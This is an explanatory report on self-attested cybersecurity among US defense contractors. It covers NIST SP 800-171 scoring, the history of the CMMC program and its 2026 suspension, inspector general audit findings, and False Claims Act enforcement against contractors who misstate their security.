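# Self-attested cybersecurity in US defense contracting, the move to CMMC, and what it predicts for AI developers

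## What defense contractors had to protect and how they scored themselves

The US military buys weapons, parts, software and research from well over 200,000 companies and universities, known together as the defense industrial base. Many of these suppliers handle government information that is sensitive but not classified, and since 2013 the Department of Defense has required them by contract to protect it. For most of that time, the department rarely checked whether they did. It awarded contracts based on suppliers' own statements that they would meet the rules, a practice known as self-attestation.

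In 2019 the department announced that it would move away from this model and build an inspection program, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. On July 13, 2026 the department, which now signs its documents as the Department of War, suspended the phase that would have brought in private outside assessors on a large scale, which was due on November 10. For now the department can require only self-assessments under the program, according to its *About CMMC*, and government staff inspect a few selected companies. A task force is reviewing the program and by late October had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

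Self-attestation therefore remains the norm for defense suppliers. Companies that train the most capable AI models also mostly judge their own security, so the defense record is relevant to them too. Understanding that record requires knowing what the suppliers promised and how they scored their own compliance.

### The information

Federal contract information is the less sensitive of the two kinds of information that suppliers must protect. It covers anything the government supplies, or a company produces, under a contract for goods or services that is not meant for publication, such as an unpublished delivery schedule for truck tires. It does not include simple payment data. Companies that hold federal contract information must follow fifteen basic practices, including limiting computer access to authorized users, escorting visitors and keeping protection against malicious software up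 to date.

Controlled unclassified information, or CUI, is the kind that matters most for the rest of this report. It is information that the government holds, or that a company holds on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. An engineering drawing of a missile part is a typical example. President Obama created the category by executive order in November 2010. Before that, federal agencies used more than 100 different markings for such material, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established the present program. The order gave them one system, though offices have not applied it evenly.

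CUI gets onto a contractor's computers either because the department sends a marked document or because the contractor creates the information while doing the work. A machine shop that writes its own process sheet for a turbine blade has probably created CUI, and it has to recognize this without anyone else marking the document.

Unclassified data held by defense contractors can still be valuable to a foreign state. Engineering drawings, specifications, process sheets, test data and source code all sit on ordinary company networks. A single drawing may reveal little, but together these files can describe how to build a weapon. The Department of Defense argued in *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), an interim rule on assessing contractors, that the aggregate loss of such information from its supply chain can undercut American technical advantages. It also cited a 2019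 audit by its Inspector General, which warned that intruders could use weak contractor networks to extract information about some of the country's most valuable defense technologies. If a subcontractor three tiers down has the same file as the prime contractor, a thief can steal it from the subcontractor instead.

The rule also cites an estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. That figure covers all industries and all kinds of attack, so it is very weak evidence of how much defense suppliers have lost.

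### The clause and the standard

A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires defense contractors to protect CUI. (DFARS is the Pentagon's supplement to the federal purchasing regulations.) The first version of the clause, usually called the 7012 clause, dates from November 2013 and covered only technical information with military or space applications. In June 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, published Special Publication 800-171, a set of security requirements for organizations outside the government that hold CUI. The Pentagon rewrote the clause around that document the same year. A final rule in the Federal Register (2016) then confirmed that the clause covered every category of CUI.

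Under the clause's current text, the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), contractors had to meet NIST SP 800-171 as soon as practical and no later than December 31, 2017. Some accounts, including *The CMMC Transition and Its Cybersecurity Implications* (Sekiteri, 2025), mistakenly give this deadline as the date the clause took effect, but the clause had already been in contracts for four years by then. On contracts awarded before October 2017, a company also had to tell the department's chief information officer, within 30 days of the award, which requirements it had not yet met.

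The clause also requires a contractor to report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and put the same clause into any subcontract that involves CUI. A companion Department of Defense regulation, also called *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, bars contracting officers, the officials who sign for the government, from treating a reported incident by itself as proof of inadequate security. This makes it safer for a company to report a breach, and it means that a breach on its own does not establish that the company's attestation was false.

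NIST SP 800-171 has 110 requirements in fourteen families. Some are technical, such as requiring a second proof of identity besides a password (multifactor authentication) and encrypting CUI on mobile devices. Others are managerial, such as training staff, screening people before giving them access, and logging who enters the building. NIST issued a third revision in May 2024, but a Pentagon order holds contractors to the second. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* summarizes the order.

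Under a companion provision in the Department of Defense's calls for bids, number 7008, a company that submitted an offer thereby represented that it would implement the requirements. It did not have to fill in a form or send evidence. Signing the contract made the promise binding. In its interim rule, the department conceded that neither the 7012 clause nor the clause for federal contract information gave it a way to verify implementation before awarding a contract.

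In 2020 the Department of Defense described bidders as attesting that they *will* implement the requirements, but in its 2024 program rule it described the same provision as a representation that the requirements *have been met*. A company with a dozen gaps and a sincere intention to close them could honestly make only the first statement.

### How a company could comply with requirements still open

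Two documents made the gaps acceptable. The first is the system security plan, which NIST has required since November 2016. It describes where a company's network begins and ends, what other systems it connects to, and how the company meets each of the 110 requirements. The second is the plan of action, which states how and when the company will meet each requirement it does not yet meet.

Under the department's 2020 reading of its own rules, a company could comply with NIST SP 800-171 either by implementing all 110 requirements or by documenting the ones it had not implemented and saying when it would. For example, a company without multifactor authentication could note the gap in its security plan and write a plan of action to install the system by the following June. The standard sets no time limit and requires no intermediate milestones, so the company could miss that date and move it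 to December. Meanwhile, it could keep receiving and storing CUI.

The department acknowledged in its interim rule that contractors could handle CUI with requirements unmet and no enforceable timeline for closing the gaps. In practice, the 2017 security deadline became closer to a deadline for paperwork. The department later pointed out that a company that fails to comply within reason still faces the ordinary remedies for breach of contract, but those remedies can be used only if someone discovers the failure.

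### The score

In February 2019 a senior Pentagon official told the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees signed contracts, to develop a standard way of measuring contractors' compliance with NIST SP 800-171. The agency's assessors tried a method on pilot companies that year. The version still in use, the *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), gives each security plan a single score.

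A company starts with 110 points, one for each requirement, and subtracts points for each requirement it has not implemented. It subtracts more for gaps that could do more harm.

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Largest possible loss | What a gap could lead to | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 210 | Serious exploitation of the network, or theft of CUI | No control over removable media |
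| 3 | 14 | 42 | A specific, confined effect | CUI unencrypted on mobile devices |
| 1 | 51 | 51 | A limited or indirect effect | Users can recycle old passwords |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | 10 | Depends on how much is in place | Multifactor authentication for only some users |
| No value | 1 | 0 | No score at all | No security plan |

The deductions add up to 313, so the lowest possible score is 110 minus 313, or -203. A company needs a security plan to get any score, even -203. Without one, the assessor records that the assessment could not be completed and that the company does not comply with the 7012 clause.

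Suppose a machine shop has a security plan and meets 95 of the 110 requirements. Five of its fifteen gaps lose it 5 points each: it does not scan for vulnerabilities, train staff for their security duties, review its audit logs together, control removable media or block network traffic by default. Four lose it 3 points each: employees have wider access than their jobs need, mobile devices hold unencrypted CUI, nobody screens new staff, and nobody checks diagnostic disks for malicious code. The other six, such as computers that do not lock when idle and unescorted visitors, lose it 1 point each. The shop loses 25, 12 and 6 points, 43 in all, and scores 67 out of 110.

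A score of 67 means a company lost 43 points, not that it met 67 requirements or 67% of them. It could have lost those points through nine gaps (eight worth 5 points and one worth 3) or forty-three gaps worth 1 point each, and the two networks would be weak in quite different ways. The Pentagon's database records the total but not the individual items, so an official who sees 67 cannot tell which kind of gaps the company has.

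A plan of action helped a company count as compliant, but it does not raise the company's score. If a company has rolled out multifactor authentication to 75 percent of its users and has a plan for the rest, the method still treats the requirement as not implemented. Only two requirements allow partial credit. A company loses 3 points instead of 5 if it uses multifactor authentication for remote and privileged users but not for everyone. It also loses 3 instead of 5 if it encrypts CUI with software that has not passed the government's validation tests.

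The method leaves room for judgment elsewhere. A requirement counts as implemented despite a "temporary deficiency", such as a software patch that invalidates an encryption module's certification. The method sets no standard duration for a temporary deficiency, requiring only that the duration be reasonable. A requirement also counts as implemented despite a lasting exception for unusual equipment, such as a specialized manufacturing machine that cannot run modern security software, if the security plan describes the exception. These are ordinary professional judgments for a government assessor, but a company assessing itself with a contract at stake can use each one to raise its score.

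### Posting the score, and who checked it

Until late 2020, no general rule required contractors to calculate a score or show it to anyone. The department's interim rule, published that September, changed this from November 30. A company subject to NIST SP 800-171 now needed an assessment no more than three years old, with the result recorded in the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS), the Pentagon's database on its suppliers. Contracting officers had to check for that record before awarding or extending a contract. Prime contractors had to make sure their subcontractors also had a current assessment.

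The entry gave only the company's identifying code, the name of its security plan and a brief description of how the plan was organized, the date of the assessment, the total score, and the date on which the company expected to reach 110. The company attached no evidence, and the version of the clause in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) allowed it to send these details by encrypted email. The department estimated that a company would need thirty minutes to calculate the score and fifteen to submit it, at a cost of about $74, because it assumed that any contractor should already know which requirements it had not met. That reasoning holds for a company with an accurate security plan. In forty-five minutes, a company without one could do little more than make up a score, because checking 110 requirements against a live network takes far longer.

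The law firm Wiley told its clients in *Interim Rule on CMMC and NIST 800 171 Assessments* that the rule set no minimum score for winning a contract, so a company could post a negative score, give a future date for reaching 110, and remain eligible. In principle, this removed a reason to lie. But bidders had no assurance that buyers would ignore the score, and the department, in explaining its cost estimates, assumed that companies would give the task to senior staff because the score "may well determine whether or not the company is awarded the contract."

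The department distinguished three kinds of assessment, and it attached a stated level of confidence to each.

| | Basic | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The contractor | Trained Pentagon staff, mainly from the office running the program | Trained Pentagon staff |
| What they do | Review the security plan and calculate the score | Read the plan, look for descriptions that fall short, question the company | Check that the measures exist, through scan results, inventories and demonstrations |
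| Confidence in the score | Low | Medium | High |
| Estimated cost to a small company | $75 | $909 | $50,676 |
| Expected number a year | About 13,000 | 200 | 110 |

All three assessments use the same 110-point scale. The department rated the basic assessment "Low" because the company generates the score itself, yet it awarded most of its contracts on that evidence. The medium assessment is still mostly a review of documents, so a well-written plan for a badly run network could pass it. An outsider sees the controls working only in a high assessment, which assessors prefer to do on site. They developed a remote version during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the department warned that it could not cover every requirement.

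The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), a team inside the Defense Contract Management Agency, conducts most high assessments. It chooses companies based on the importance of the programs they support, known threats or incidents, and requests from Pentagon leaders, and it usually gives them three to six months to prepare. A company that disagrees with a medium or high result has 14 business days to supply more evidence. By October 2024, DIBCAC had assessed 357 entities, including the major prime contractors. At the planned rate of 110 high assessments a year, it would have completed more than 400 by then.

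The department was awarding contracts with the 7012 clause to an average of 39,204 different companies a year, so 310 medium and high assessments a year would reach fewer than one in a hundred of them. Not all of these companies handle CUI, and the department could not say how many do. It said its own staff could not visit some 220,000 contractors every three years, and gave this as a reason for using private assessors under CMMC.

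In 2026 the department deleted the 2020 provision it had used to ask bidders for a current score, and companies now post self-assessments only as part of CMMC (JD Supra, *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR 'Overhaul'*). A separate clause still covers medium and high assessments. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the memorandum that carries out the July suspension, program offices may still require a CMMC self-assessment. If they do, a company official must affirm every year that the company still complies. Companies with CUI must also score at least 88 points, so the machine shop, with 67, would fall short. If a program office doesn't require a self-assessment, the company must still meet all 110 requirements under the 7012 clause, but the new text doesn't require it to post a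 score.

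## The case for outside certification

Between 2019 and 2025 the Pentagon argued that it could no longer rely on its suppliers' unchecked statements about their own security, and that a company should have to show its security to an outsider before winning a contract. Foreign governments were copying weapons data from contractors' ordinary office networks. Contractors had promised to protect that data, but auditors often found basic protections missing, and the officials managing the contracts had mostly not checked.

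The department's inspector general, which audits it from within, supplied most of the evidence for outside certification. The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the outside assessors, also supported certification, but it had a stake in the outcome because it would have little to do otherwise.

### The stolen submarine data

In January and February 2018, Chinese government hackers broke into the network of a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center, a Navy organization in Rhode Island that develops submarine technology and underwater weapons. They took 614 gigabytes of files, according to The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, published that June.

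The files covered Sea Dragon, a closely held project to give submarines a supersonic anti-ship missile. The Pentagon had requested or spent more than $300 million on it since late 2015. The hackers also took sensor data, information about the cryptographic systems in submarine radio rooms, and the Navy submarine development unit's electronic warfare library. James Stavridis, a retired admiral, told the newspaper that the library could give China a reasonable idea of what the US knew about its radars.

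All of this was on the contractor's unclassified network. Officials said the material would count as classified when combined, and the department later cited the same concern about accumulation in its 2020 rule. Earlier reports prepared for the Pentagon had listed Chinese thefts of designs for the F-35 fighter, the Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems, and the Littoral Combat Ship.

The theft showed how much the country could lose through one supplier, but it is weaker evidence about self-attestation. Officials did not name the company, and neither the Post nor Defense News' *Chinese hackers steal sensitive Navy program data* (2018) reported whether it had met the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. A state intelligence service might also have broken into a fully compliant network. On June 8, the day Defense News carried the story, the Secretary of Defense asked the inspector general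 to investigate whether contractors were protecting such information.

### Security as a reason to buy

That same month the department told a House committee that it wanted security to become a "fourth pillar" of its purchasing, on a par with cost, schedule and performance. The initiative, called "Deliver Uncompromised", aimed to get companies to see security "as a key differentiator" instead of a cost (quoted in Hogan Lovells' *Supply chain*, 2018).

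In August the MITRE Corporation, a government-funded research organization, published a strategy called *Deliver Uncompromised* (Nissen, Gronager and colleagues, 2018). Officials and executives had been complaining publicly since 2010 that the government tolerated contractors who repeatedly delivered "compromised" products, according to the law firm Wiley's *MITRE Report Recommends Critical Changes to Supply Chain Security*. *Deliver Uncompromised* argued that adversaries now preferred to exploit these weaknesses instead of fighting the US directly. According to Roll Call's *Cost Isn't Everything. Pentagon Should Judge Contractors on Cybersecurity, Report Says* (2018), the strategy advised the Pentagon to write new security measures into its requirements and to reward bidders with better security.

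A buyer can only reward better security if it can tell which bidder has it. Under the 7012 clause every bidder made the same promise, so the buyer could not use it to tell a company that had spent heavily on its network from one that had spent nothing. The careful company had higher costs. This is probably the best economic argument for some kind of outside check, and it holds even if most contractors are honest.

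### The Navy's review

In October 2018, after several serious losses of data, the Secretary of the Navy ordered an outside review of how the service governed its cybersecurity. The resulting *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) drew on 85 interviews, 31 site visits and a reading of past policy. It reported that foreign competitors had breached critical contractors "with impunity" for years. The department relied on information sharing and self-reporting to learn about its suppliers' vulnerabilities and breaches, and the review concluded that this "after the fact system has demonstrably failed."

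This much-quoted verdict is about how companies report weaknesses and break-ins, not about their claims to comply with NIST SP 800-171. Both systems are flawed, though, because the government learns only what the company tells it. Bayer and colleagues noted that companies were often slow to report incidents despite the 72-hour rule, partly to avoid embarrassment.

The reviewers had more direct evidence on compliance. In 2018 the Navy's acquisition office had told program managers to write stricter security terms into contracts, with aggressive deadlines. The reviewers found that nobody had enforced the deadlines, the extra audits had not started, and naval investigators still had no permission to scan contractors' networks. The Pentagon had also told large contractors, in a memorandum, to track their subcontractors' compliance, and the reviewers found no accountability for that either.

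The review's list of steps for securing the industrial base does not include outside certification, however. It does include monthly threat briefings and a say for suppliers in deciding what to protect first. Bayer and colleagues thought companies were as motivated as anyone in uniform to protect their designs, if the government told them about threats early. They also criticized the Navy's habit of valuing "compliance over outcomes", a complaint that critics could later make about any program built on a checklist.

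### What auditors found on contractors' networks

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined actual networks. The auditors chose 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million, then dropped 17 whose contracts had expired, who held no CUI, or who kept it only on government networks. They added one contractor from a 2018 audit to see whether it had fixed its problems. One of the resulting ten used government equipment, and the auditors discussed only a security incident there, in which classified information sat in a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years. The findings on security controls come from the other nine networks.

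All nine contractors had deficiencies. By the auditors' summary count, seven did not enforce multifactor authentication, and seven did not enforce strong passwords. Six were slow to fix vulnerabilities, and six let staff store CUI on removable media without adequate safeguards. One company let anyone try three passwords every 25 minutes, indefinitely, and logged activity on only 18 of its more than 200 machines. Another gave every user of a system holding CUI the same level of access.

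Eight of those nine networks came from the sample of 26. If the auditors had chosen those eight at random, finding a gap in every one would imply, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 69 percent of similar contractors had some gap. They did not choose the sample at random, so that figure shows only what eight cases could support under ideal conditions. A single gap among 110 requirements is also easy to find, and in 2019 a company could have a gap and still be compliant if it had documented the gap and planned a fix. The kind of gap is stronger evidence, since seven of the nine companies lacked protections as basic as a second proof of identity.

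The audit's most common finding is also its least convincing. Eight contractors left idle computers unlocked for too long or did not properly limit failed logins. NIST SP 800-171 requires both controls but sets no numbers. The auditors used the Pentagon's internal limits of 15 minutes and three attempts, which did not bind contractors. They accepted that five of the companies had met the intent of the rule on failed logins. They recommended making the internal limits binding on contractors, along with 15-character passwords. The Pentagon chief information officer's office refused, saying that the government-wide CUI regulation forbade it.

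The auditors' criticism of the government is better supported, because it comes from the officials' own accounts. The Army Corps of Engineers' representative on one contract did not know the 7012 clause. A Navy lawyer considered a contractor's self-certification sufficient oversight. A Missile Defense Agency official believed two contractors complied because they had written security plans. In a September 2017 memorandum, the Pentagon had told officials that the clause did not require the government to monitor implementation. The department had 48,663 contracts with those 12,075 companies and could not say which of them involved CUI.

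The auditors wanted the department's own contracting offices to validate compliance before each award and at least once a year afterward. They did not propose private assessors. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes CMMC as the department's response to this audit, but the department itself chose the form of that response.

### The same failures over five years

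The DoD Inspector General's *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (November 2023) pools the results of five audits from 2018 to 2023. The audits covered missile defense contractors, the nine networks above, artificial intelligence projects, universities and other research contractors, and the department's handling of CUI. The auditors assessed 29 contractors in total.

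The report's second group of companies comes from the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative, which the Justice Department started in October 2021 to pursue contractors suspected of lying about their security. The inspector general's staff reviewed security plans, incident reports and outside assessments for five of these investigations.

| Weakness | Contractors in the 2019 audit (nine networks) | Audits that found it (of five) | Fraud investigations that found it (of five) |
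|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities not found or fixed in time | 6 not fixed, 2 not found | 4 | 5 |
| Weak passwords or no multifactor authentication | 7 for each | 4 | 2 |
| CUI unprotected on removable media | 6 | 4 | Not listed |
| Activity logs not produced or reviewed | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Poor physical security | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weak locks on idle sessions or failed logins | 8 | 3 | Not listed |
| No scanning for malicious code | Not listed | 2 | 4 |
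| Old accounts left active | Not listed | 1 | 3 |

The last two columns do not give failure rates for the industry. An audit counts if the weakness turned up at any of its contractors, so "four of five" does not mean that 80 percent of companies had the problem. The five companies under investigation were included because someone suspected them of fraud. The auditors tested only the families of requirements they considered especially critical, not all fourteen. The table does show that auditors kept finding the same basic gaps at missile contractors, universities and other suppliers, years after the December 2017 deadline for closing them.

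The inspector general's five audits also repeatedly found that officials had no process for checking compliance. The audits made 116 recommendations, and 24 were still open in October 2023. Seven of those dated from the 2019 audit, including the recommendation that contracting offices verify compliance before awarding a contract. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) pointed out that the department's 2020 interim rule did not apply to existing contracts unless officials extended them.

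DIBCAC, the government's own team of assessors, had examined far more companies than the auditors had. The Department of Defense's 2024 program rule gives the number of these assessments but not the scores, so readers cannot compare the scores with what the companies had claimed.

In an industry survey reported by MeriTalk, contractors' average self-assessed score was -25 in 2022, -15 in 2023 and -12 in 2024. Only 67 percent of respondents to the latest survey said they had posted a score. These companies openly reported an average far below the standard their contracts required them to meet. The latest scores are much higher, but respondents are less confident about them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. A survey cannot show whether the networks improved or only the scores did, and the department argued that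 it needed someone to inspect the networks.

### The first version of CMMC

Congress also directed the Secretary of Defense, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, to develop a consistent framework for the cybersecurity of the industrial base. The interim rule of September 2020, which made contractors post their scores, also set out the first version of CMMC, to be phased in over five years.

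CMMC 1.0 had five levels, and every level required a certificate from an outside assessor, even for companies that held only federal contract information. Level 3, for companies with CUI, added 20 practices to the 110 NIST requirements. Assessors also had to judge whether a company had made security part of its routine, which is the "maturity" in the program's name. A company with any unmet requirement could not get a certificate, even if it had a good plan to fix the gap.

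The department's own staff could not visit every supplier, so it relied on private assessors, whom the contractors would pay. In March 2020 it signed a memorandum with a new accreditation body, now called the Cyber AB, to oversee the accreditation, training and certification of assessors. Only DIBCAC, a government body, is authorized to assess the private assessment organizations, according to its parent agency, DCMA.

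### Why the second version kept self-assessment

About 750 public comments on the interim rule led the department to start an internal review in March 2021. In November it announced CMMC 2.0, with three levels. The new version dropped the two intermediate levels, the practices the department had added to NIST's list and the judgments about maturity. It also allowed companies to assess themselves at Level 1 and, for some contracts, at Level 2.

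GAO attributes the revision to concerns about the complexity of the first framework. One of the department's stated goals was to ensure accountability "while minimizing barriers to compliance". Certifying every supplier would have made a company with a truck-tire contract pay for an inspection and taken assessors' time for information whose loss would do little harm. The revised program reserved outside assessment for work where losing the information would do more harm, and the department decided which kind of assessment each contract needed.

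This is a sensible way to ration inspections, but it weakens the principle behind them, because some companies with CUI would still judge themselves on the same 110 requirements that auditors had found so many contractors failing. The department responded by making self-assessment more formal. Submitting an offer is no longer enough. Under CMMC 2.0, a senior official must affirm each year in the Pentagon's supplier database that the company still complies, so if the statement is false, the government knows who made it and when.

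### The three levels

The program rule of October 15, 2024 turned this design into regulation. It defines four kinds of assessment across the three levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 (self-assessed) | Level 2 (certified) | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Federal contract information | CUI | CUI | CUI tied to critical programs or high-value assets |
| Requirements | 15 basic practices | 110 from NIST SP 800-171 | The same 110 | The same 110, plus 24 stricter ones |
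| Who assesses | The company | The company | An accredited private assessor | DIBCAC |
| How often | Every year | Every three years | Every three years | Every three years |
| What passes | All 15 | 110 points, or at least 88 if the company closes the permitted gaps within 180 days | The same | Level 2 certification first, then the 24, with 180 days to close permitted gaps |
| What a senior official affirms | Continuing compliance, every year | Continuing compliance, after each assessment and every year | The same | The same |

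The 180-day limit is the biggest change for a company with known gaps. Under the 7012 clause alone, a plan of action had no enforceable deadline. CMMC gives a company with at least 88 points a conditional status and 180 days to close the remaining gaps. If a second assessment doesn't confirm the fixes, the status expires and the government can use the ordinary remedies for breach of contract.

A company that scores 88 or higher can still fail, because only some gaps, in general those worth a single point, may be fixed after the assessment. A company that loses five points for lacking multifactor authentication but meets every other requirement scores 105 and fails, while one with fifteen permitted one-point gaps scores 95 and gets conditional status. Restricting which gaps are permitted makes up for some of what a single total leaves out.

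The rule also bars contracting officers from awarding or extending a contract that specifies a level, or exercising an option on it, unless the company has a current passing result and affirmation. Subcontractors at every tier that handle the information need the appropriate status too. A company with a negative score could still win work under the 2020 rule, but it would be ineligible for these contracts. In its 2023 proposal for the program rule, the Department of Defense named consistent verification as a key difference from the 7012 clause.

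### The planned phases

A second rule, in force from November 10, 2025, put CMMC into defense contracts. The department planned to extend the requirements over three years, in four phases:

| Phase | Planned start | What new contracts would require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or Level 2 |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | Certification by an accredited assessor at Level 2, where the information called for it |
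| 3 | November 10, 2027 | Government certification at Level 3, and Level 2 certification before officials extended contracts already awarded under the program |
| 4 | November 10, 2028 | The full program in all applicable contracts, including extensions |

Program offices could ask for outside certification earlier than the schedule required, and companies could seek it voluntarily before the contract rule took effect. The department expected 135 private assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. It estimated that 8,350 medium and large entities would eventually need one to win contracts.

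Phase 1 began on schedule. Companies had to complete another self-assessment, this time with a stricter passing mark and an executive's affirmation. Outside checks were to become mandatory in Phase 2, which the department suspended in July 2026.

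## The case for self-attestation backed by fraud suits and spot checks

A buyer can rely on its suppliers' own statements if the penalties for lying are heavy and someone checks enough of the statements. Income tax for the self-employed works roughly this way, and since July 2026 the Pentagon has in effect used a similar system for its contractors. While it reviews CMMC, it enforces NIST SP 800-171 through self-assessments and selected government-led assessments, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*. The department justified this by the cost of certification, not by confidence in fraud law. But the case for the arrangement depends largely on how fraud law works, because that law makes it dangerous for a company to post a false self-assessment.

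### When an accurate invoice is a false claim

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army. A company is liable under the Act if it knowingly presents "a false or fraudulent claim for payment" or knowingly uses a false statement material to such a claim, according to the federal appeals ruling in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (Branch, 2026).

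A claim is a request for federal money, usually an invoice. In the simplest fraud, a shop bills for 100 turbine blades and ships 80. In cybersecurity cases the invoice is usually accurate. Suppose the machine shop with a true score of 67 posts a score of 110 and wins a two-year Navy contract worth $2 million. It delivers every blade on time and sends 24 monthly invoices, which bill only for blades the Navy received.

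The government could argue that the shop won the contract by lying, which makes every invoice under it false. It could also argue that billing under a contract implies that the company has kept the contract's important terms. The Supreme Court accepted a version of this second theory, called implied certification, in *Universal Health Services v. United States ex rel. Escobar* (2016). A Massachusetts clinic had billed Medicaid for counseling by staff who lacked the required qualifications, using codes that described specific services and job titles. The Court held that such bills could be misleading half-truths, but left open whether a bare request for payment implies anything. Implied certification fits the machine shop less well than the clinic, because an invoice for blades describes the blades and not who could open the drawings. The posted score avoids this difficulty because it is itself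 a false statement.

### What the company knew, and whether it mattered

Under the Act, "knowing" covers actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government does not have to prove intent to defraud. An owner who hears from a technician that nobody reviews the logs, and posts a score of 110 anyway, has actual knowledge. One who asks the technician to hold back the scan results until the score is posted is deliberately ignorant. One who enters 110 after half an hour with a checklist, without looking at the network, is probably reckless. The Act does not punish an owner who studied the requirements and honestly misread one.

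In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacy prices, the Supreme Court held that the test is what the company itself believed, not what a reasonable company might have believed. This matters where the scoring method calls for judgment. If the shop privately thought its server had gone unpatched too long to count as a "temporary deficiency", its lawyers cannot defend that label later by finding a reading of the term that would have allowed it.

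A false statement must also be material, meaning that it has a natural tendency to influence payment or could influence it. *Escobar* made this test demanding. A violation is not automatically material because the contract calls the requirement a condition of payment, and minor violations are not enough. If the government pays a claim in full while actually knowing of the violation, that is very strong evidence that the violation was immaterial.

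Contractors sued for fraud can point out that the Pentagon's inspector general reported for years that suppliers lacked basic protections, and the department kept paying them. The government can answer that officials rarely knew which company had which gap. That answer is awkward, since the main reason they didn't know is that they hadn't checked.

### Damages, penalties and the whistleblower's share

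A company that loses a False Claims Act suit pays three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. The penalty is between $14,308 and $28,619, according to Sidley Austin's *Department of Justice Announces 2025 Inflationary Adjustments to FCA Penalties* (2025). Those amounts still apply in 2026 because a government shutdown stopped work on the price data needed for the yearly adjustment, according to the White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

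For the machine shop's 24 invoices, the penalties would total between $343,392 and $686,856. Damages are much harder to predict. If a court decided that poor security made the contract worth 5 percent less to the Navy, the shop would owe three times $100,000, or $300,000. If the court decided that the whole contract was worthless, the shop would owe three times $2 million, or $6 million. The Act lets a court reduce the multiplier to two for a company that reports its own violation within 30 days of discovering it and cooperates fully, which gives companies some reason to correct a bad score quickly.

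Either the Attorney General or a private whistleblower can bring these cases. A whistleblower's case is called a *qui tam* suit, and the whistleblower is called a relator. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, which gives the government at least 60 days to investigate without the company knowing. The government can then take over the case or leave the whistleblower to pursue it. A successful whistleblower normally receives 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government takes over, and 25 to 30 percent, the maximum, if it does not. If the shop settled for $500,000 after a government takeover, its former network administrator would normally collect between $75,000 and $125,000.

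Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits under the False Claims Act in fiscal year 2025, and their cases brought in $5.34 billion of the $6.88 billion recovered under the Act, according to the law firm Phelps Dunbar. These figures cover every industry, and health care companies are among the most frequent targets, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone sues over a security score.

### Why a signed score makes a case easier to prove

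The posted score and the yearly affirmation change what the government has to prove. *CMMC Phase 1 Begins November 10* (DeLong, Goertz and Hontos, 2025) warned contractors that both created new enforcement risks.

| What the government must show | With only the 7012 clause | With a CMMC self-assessment and yearly affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The statement was false | The company promised to implement the requirements, and a plan of action could excuse a gap | The company stated a number, which an assessor can recalculate by the same method |
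| The company knew | Investigators must establish who understood the gaps when the invoices went out | A named senior official vouched for compliance, and doing so without checking may be reckless |
| It mattered | Officials routinely paid without checking compliance | Officials may not award the contract without a passing result |

The new evidence is strongest when the true score is below the passing mark, as with the machine shop, because an honest score would have cost the company the contract. A company with a true score of 95 whose gaps CMMC permits could have won the contract, at least conditionally, and could argue that reporting 110 did not affect the award. Under the 2020 rule, which set no minimum score, even the machine shop could have made that argument.

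The time between the two scores also complicates the comparison. Government assessors gave the Navy contractor LOGZONE a score of -170 in February 2024, more than two years after it had posted a perfect 110, according to Sidley Austin's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor*. A network's security can get worse in two years, but it is hard to explain a 280-point drop that way.

The July 2026 policy doesn't require program offices to ask for a signed score. Without one, a fraud case will usually rest on the kind of evidence in the table's middle column. The strongest version of self-attestation would require a score and an affirmation from every company that holds CUI.

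### The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative

The Justice Department launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative on October 6, 2021, to use the False Claims Act against contractors and grant recipients who misrepresent their security. By the end of 2025 it had produced 16 settlements worth more than $80 million, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*, an analysis by Hogan Lovells lawyers. Seven of the settlements, worth nearly $50 million, came in 2025.

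Most of the cases began with whistleblowers. The government typically investigated for a long time and joined a case only to settle it. It filed its own complaint in only one whistleblower's case, against Georgia Tech's research corporation, which settled before a court ruled on the government's arguments. The Justice Department has therefore collected a good deal of money without establishing in court that a false security score is material or how to measure the damages.

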